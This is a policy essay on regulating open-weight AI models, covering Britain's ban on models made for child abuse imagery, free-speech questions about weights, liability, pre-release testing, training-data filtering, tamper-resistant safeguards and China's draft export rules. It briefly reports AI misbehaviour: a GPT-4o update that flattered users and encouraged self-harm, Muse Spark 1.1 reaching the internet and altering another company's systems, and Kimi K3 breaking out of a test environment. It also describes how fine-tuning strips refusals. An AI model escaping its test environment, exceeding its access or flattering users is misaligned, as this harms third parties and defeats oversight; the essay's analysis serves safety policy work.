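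Before the Crime and Policing Act 2026, AI-generated child sexual abuse images were illegal in Britain, but models made to produce them were not. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* explains that offenders train ordinary models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, found a web page linking to models made to generate images of 128 named victims.

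The offence depends on what somebody made or adapted the model for, not on what it can do. Stable Diffusion 1.5 would therefore probably fall outside it, even though researchers warned that the model could still produce images of child abuse. According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The offence targets specialised derivatives, which have few users and are unlikely to be removed by market competition.

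The ban's starting date is less clear. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only certain provisions took effect on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a law firm's guide for police forces. Section 255 lets ministers decide when section 72 starts, and the official text still marked section 72 as not in force on 25 August. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) nevertheless describes adapting and distributing such models as already illegal.

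Once in force, a possession offence applies to old files as well as new ones. Separate offences in the same Act, covering certain kinds of extreme pornography, took effect on 6 November. The Indian Express' *UK to ban porn depicting strangulation, incest from November 6* (2026) reports official guidance that possession is a continuing act, so anyone who already had such images needed to delete them before that date. The same reasoning would apply to a model downloaded years earlier.

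But police can't see what is on a private disk, so they will mostly find these models when they search a suspect's devices for another reason. The Act also lets border officers make a traveller unlock a device if they reasonably suspect it contains abuse material. A scan then takes about 15 seconds, but only recognises images already in a police database. Police could build a similar list of known models, but it would be as easy to evade as file matching on a hosting platform.

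The Act gives hosting companies a reason to remove such models, but little reason to look for them. A host commits no offence if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and promptly removes the file once it finds out. Hugging Face could therefore keep waiting for complaints. Directors can be personally guilty if their company commits the offence with their consent or connivance, which might make them take complaints more seriously.

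Possession offences can also obstruct safety work. In November 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced plans for authorised testers and acknowledged that criminal liability had prevented developers from testing whether their models could produce abuse images (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, 2025). The 2026 Act therefore lets ministers permit chosen organisations to possess the banned models for testing.

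Such exceptions are manageable when almost nobody has a legitimate reason to own the model. They would be much harder to write for a language model that never refuses, since security firms, hobbyists and criminals may all have the same file. Parliament was more cautious about "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: overarching factsheet* lists making, adapting and supplying the tools under that offence, but not possessing them.

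Liability for publishing and a ban on possession therefore suit different models. Liability can influence the developer of a general-purpose model before any copies exist, and courts have to reach only one company. A possession ban can cover copies that began circulating years ago, but police have to enforce it against each owner. It will deter people who fear prison but have little effect on those who trust encryption to hide their copies.

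MacCarthy would ban any open-weight model that has failed a mandatory safety assessment. He answers the objection that only criminals would keep such a model by pointing out that governments also ban guns and child pornography. He argues that criminals would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on a large company's cloud, both of which American law can reach. This fairly describes most people's access to Kimi K3, but not their access to a model that fits on a gaming graphics card and spreads over BitTorrent. Model files are also easier to copy than guns. Still, a ban could reduce a model's use without stopping every criminal, and most companies would comply.

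### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, a rule against publishing weights might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. If courts treated weights as fully protected speech, they would probably apply strict scrutiny to a ban, a test that few laws pass. The government would have to show that the ban serves a compelling interest and is the least restrictive way to do so.

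Legal scholars disagree about whether weights qualify as protected speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights are mainly instructions for machines. Another article in Lawfare, an American legal publication, claims that language models are "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. A third, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, replies that a chatbot's answers aren't communications from one human to another, since its developers may reject the opinions it gives. The article accepts that some AI laws could still be unconstitutional.

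Courts have not always applied strict scrutiny to restrictions on publishing computer code, although Gomes writes that they have consistently treated code as speech and applied that test. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for decrypting DVDs. The judges agreed that code was speech, but they applied a less demanding test because the order targeted what the program did and not what it expressed. A rule against weights that help people make a virus could rely on the same distinction.

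Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. This seems sensible, because a law designed to pass the stricter test would also pass the weaker one.

The objection is strongest against rules that require permission before publication, which courts especially distrust. It is weaker against damages for harm that has already happened, though the threat of damages can also silence people. In 1997 another appeals court allowed relatives of murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. A company that releases a general-purpose model would not concede this, though someone who advertises a model for writing ransomware has come close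 to admitting the same intent.

A ban on possession like section 72 might fail in some cases in the United States. In a 1969 case about obscene films, the Supreme Court held that the state can't punish people merely for having obscene material at home. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on that decision to dismiss a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children, while letting other charges go ahead, and the government appealed. British law has no such exception for the home, and *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) discusses this difference. However, the 1969 protection doesn't cover images of real children, and a model trained on such images would probably get less protection too.

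### The cost to useful releases

Liability could also stop releases that do more good than harm. In the earlier example, suppose publishing the original model would bring other people $100 million in benefits. The release would then have a total expected value of $80 million ($30 million for the firm plus $100 million for everyone else, minus $50 million in expected harm). Under full liability the firm still wouldn't publish the model, because it would pay for all the harm and collect less than a quarter of the benefits. This is a particular problem for open weights, since most of the benefit of giving something away goes to others.

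Those benefits are real, though Nobel and colleagues think some claims about them are exaggerated. They expect open models to lower engineering costs and help smaller firms compete, but outsiders who have only the weights can't rebuild a model.

Governments could keep more of the useful releases by making developers liable only for negligence. A firm that tested its model properly and took reasonable precautions would owe nothing, even if someone misused it. But judges would have to decide what counts as reasonable in a field whose standards change every few months. A cap on damages would give developers more certainty. With a cap of $2 billion, the firm in the example would expect to pay at most $20 million and would publish, but it would do so even if the model benefited no one else.

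Another option is to leave developers alone and punish only misuse. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) complains that the policy debate is less about what AI can do than about who may build, copy and distribute it. Punishing misuse works fairly well for crimes like fraud, where police can arrest some offenders and deter others. It works badly for a pandemic, because no punishment could make up for the deaths and no developer could afford the damages.

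## Selecting before the weights are published

If no punishment could make up for the harm a model might do, somebody has to stop the model before anyone else has a copy, because nobody can recall it once the weights are published. Until then, the developer can delay, change or cancel the model, and a government has to deal with only one company.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In August it published gpt-oss-120b, which later had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts the two cases because OpenAI could not undo the second release.

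### The cost of a mistaken release

An invented example shows how much this changes the value of waiting. A developer can release a model now or test it for three months first. There is a 5% chance that the model has a dangerous ability. People would gain $10 million a month from a safe model, while a dangerous one would do $100 million of net harm a month. Three months of either testing or public use would reveal the danger.

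If the model is closed, releasing it now brings an expected gain of $28.5 million over the three months (95% × $10 million × 3) and an expected harm of $15 million (5% × $100 million × 3). After that, the developer withdraws the model if it is dangerous. Immediate release is therefore better. If the model is open and people would keep using copies for three years, the expected harm is $180 million, and waiting is much better.

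In general, testing an open model first is worthwhile if

d × p × h × T > (1 − p) × b × t

Here p is the probability that the model is dangerous, d is the chance that the test detects the danger, h is the monthly harm, T is the number of months people would use the dangerous model, b is the monthly benefit of a safe model, and t is the length of the test in months. With the numbers above, even a test that caught one dangerous model in six would justify the delay.

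The example assumes that delaying a model's release doesn't reduce its value. In practice, a model can lose its customers to newer models within a year, so a developer that delays release for long may lose most of its market.

### Testing a model after fine-tuning it for harm

Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests is a poor way to judge the risk of releasing its weights, because users can cheaply remove the refusals. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, its researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system.

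The resulting versions still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. OpenAI took this as support for publishing.

This is the right kind of test for an open model, since it measures what the model can do for someone who has disabled the safeguards. But the result is only a lower limit on the danger. It shows how far one team got with the methods of mid-2025, and another team with more time or better data might have got further. OpenAI also judged its own product against a risk level it had defined.

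### Releasing in stages

A developer can also learn about a model by giving people limited access first. Between February and November 2019, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes, and watched for misuse before releasing the largest. Today a developer would more likely offer the model through its own service before publishing the weights. If something goes wrong in the meantime, the developer can still change its plans.

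The first stage has to last long enough for problems to be discovered. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within eleven days of launching the service. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 became available through an API on 9 July 2026. According to MacCarthy, Meta disclosed on 5 August that the model had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. The model had gained access because an outside testing firm had misconfigured its own systems. If Meta had followed Moonshot's timetable, the weights would have been public for more than two weeks by then. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2.

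Even a long first stage will miss some misuse. People who want to retrain a model for harmful purposes have little reason to try it on a service that records their requests, and may wait for the weights. A developer could give selected outsiders the weights early to see how they use them, but LLaMA's weights leaked within a week of such a release.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

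A model that has never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous can't explain how to do it, even if it doesn't refuse. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this by removing documents about biological threats from the training data, then training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents and a classifier to choose which of those to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

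O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material through fine-tuning. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after training could withstand. Their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. But the models could use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so an attacker with a good search tool could supply some of what the models lacked.

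Other attempts at filtering training data have had mixed results. *Open Technical Problems* cites OpenAI's finding that a filter applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. The paper suggests that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering and does little about narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. Developers often don't report how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why one filter worked and another didn't. They may also not discover that a filter has failed until the end of an expensive training run.

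Cybersecurity is a particularly difficult case because finding and fixing a flaw takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it. It is also unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need much stricter filtering. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

Where filtering works, its effects should last longer than those of refusal training. Fine-tuning a model to sort emails may accidentally weaken its refusals, but it won't teach the model virology. Derivatives will therefore tend to lack the same knowledge as the original unless someone deliberately teaches it to them.

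### Safeguards that resist fine-tuning

Developers have also tried to make safeguards harder to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues simulated an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusted the model's weights so that the attack would fail. They reported that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues retested this method and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Small changes to the test conditions often defeated the safeguards, so the original tests had made them look more durable than they were.

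Even a more durable safeguard would only make removal harder. If removal cost $20,000 instead of $200, most hobbyists would give up, but one person who paid could publish the modified model for everyone else. The higher cost would help most against someone who wants a private version for an unusual purpose that nobody else has trained a model for.

### American testing leaves out open models

Developers decide whether to run these checks, unless a government requires them. By August 2026 the Trump administration had started a voluntary safety review of new AI models. It has revealed little about the programme, but MacCarthy writes that the review apparently excludes open-weight models. The exclusion seems to cover both Chinese models and American ones from companies such as Meta and Reflection AI. He attributes it partly to a campaign that Nvidia and the Little Tech Association led against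 plans to restrict Chinese open models.

If he is right, the government reviews the models it could still get withdrawn later and skips the ones it couldn't. That is backwards if mistakenly releasing an open model does more harm than mistakenly releasing a closed one. The government could test open models with their guardrails already removed, as OpenAI did. This would address a common defence of the exclusion, which is that testing an open model is pointless because bad actors will use a version without guardrails. MacCarthy replies to that defence by pointing out that people can also remove safety features from closed models, by fine-tuning or distilling them. His reply is weaker because the developer of a closed model can refuse to fine-tune it for a customer or block a suspicious account.

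MacCarthy would make compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling any model in the United States. That would give a Chinese developer that wants American customers a reason to submit its model before publication, but it would have much less effect on a developer that publishes first.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates advanced models, has tested at least one Chinese open model. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Kimi K3 broke out of the institute's test environment, although it didn't try to breach other companies' websites. A finding like this can prevent a release only if testers get the model before the public does.

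### China's draft export rules

China could affect more of the leading open models than any other country could, because its companies publish so many of them. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, including 23 in AI, to the list of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026) gives the text of the announcement, which invited comments until 15 November.

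Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes which models would need a licence. The draft would restrict a model's core technology, including its weights, if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

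A separate entry covers models that companies train on "important data" and offer as services. Important data is roughly information that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. Under the draft, either training on such data or having 2 trillion parameters would be enough to bring a model under the controls, though The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) treats the two as parts of the same test. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the important-data entry has exceptions, for instance if the data is lawfully available to the public. Exporting models trained on the more sensitive "core data" would be banned.

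The size limit would have the clearest effect. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, counts four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3. It finds none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the most heavily trained used about a fifth of that. The top-ten test is much vaguer because the draft doesn't name a ranking. Possible measures include how much people use a model and how efficiently its developer trained it.

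None of these conditions measures how dangerous a model is. A developer could avoid the size limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, and a much smaller one might still be good at writing malware. In ChinaTalk's view, the rules for leading models mainly protect intellectual property. Other entries in the draft address harmful uses more directly. They would ban exports of certain AI technology for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure, and would require a licence for some tools that find software vulnerabilities.

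### The exemption for public technology

The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. With this exemption, the ministries accept that they can't take back what a company has published. The exemption applies to all the AI entries, including the banned technologies, so ChinaTalk points out that it also gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

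To control an open model, the ministries would therefore have to act before its release. But the draft would grant automatic licences for open-source releases of restricted technology. In a statement reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry says that companies could essentially export as soon as they file. Officials would then learn that a company is about to publish a large model, but wouldn't normally have time to examine it. They could later use the same filing system but make the licence harder to get.

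It is unclear how automatic the licences will be. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who says it is uncertain what immediate clearance will mean in practice. He also expects that the new requirements could delay or prevent Chinese companies from working with foreign cloud providers.

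The draft would treat closed services more leniently than copies of the weights. A Chinese company could let foreigners use a restricted model through an API or an app without a licence, but would need one to install the model on a foreign customer's servers. This gives companies a reason to keep their best models closed. If they do, they can withdraw those models later, which may matter more for safety than the licensing officials' checks.

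### After the consultation

The consultation ended on 15 November without an immediate decision. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) defends the proposal but reports no outcome. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 3 December. The promised exemptions and automatic licences are not yet in force either.

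One part of the announcement took effect immediately, on 16 October, and requires companies to register before exporting any of the listed technologies. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) cites a Chinese state media account which said on 22 October that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing. State media had an interest in showing that the process was easy, but finishing within six days suggests that officials did not test the models at length.

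Developers have also become more cautious. In November, Ding and Anderson reported that Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba announced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. These decisions came after the draft, but the draft may not have caused all of them. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models would soon be able to do real harm. Companies can also make more money from a model if nobody else can host it.

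In August, before the draft, Z.AI had already carried out security reviews of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights. That gave some defenders a head start, but people still made and shared versions of GLM-5.3 without safeguards that autumn.

### Late discoveries and rival releases

A model can pass every test and still turn out to be dangerous, because people keep finding better ways to use it. For example, they can fine-tune it on new data or connect it to better search and coding tools. If a developer repeats its tests with the new tools and finds a danger, it can restrict a closed model but can only warn people about an open one. Developers could allow for this by publishing only models that fall well short of a dangerous level of capability, though nobody knows how large the margin should be.

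Another developer may also publish a similar model without testing it. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag the most advanced closed models by four months, which is shorter than the 6 to 12 months in the older research that *Open Technical Problems* cites. A company that keeps its most advanced model closed can therefore expect the public to get a comparable one fairly soon.

This can reverse the result of the earlier example. If a rival will publish an equally dangerous model in four months whatever the first developer does, releasing the first model adds only four months of harm. That is an expected $20 million, less than the $28.5 million that testing would cost in lost benefits. Testing becomes worthwhile again if the rival must also test. A shared rule is therefore worth much more than one company's restraint, and a rule that covers only American or only Chinese developers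 loses much of its value.

However, the rival's timing may depend on what the first developer does. Publishing a model gives competitors weights to build on and an unlimited supply of answers to learn from, so one company's decision to wait can slow down the others.

A delay of a few months helps more against some threats than others. Software companies can fix many vulnerabilities in that time if someone tells them where to look, as Z.AI did. In biology, where Amodei expects a defence to take years, four months would barely be enough to start work on one.
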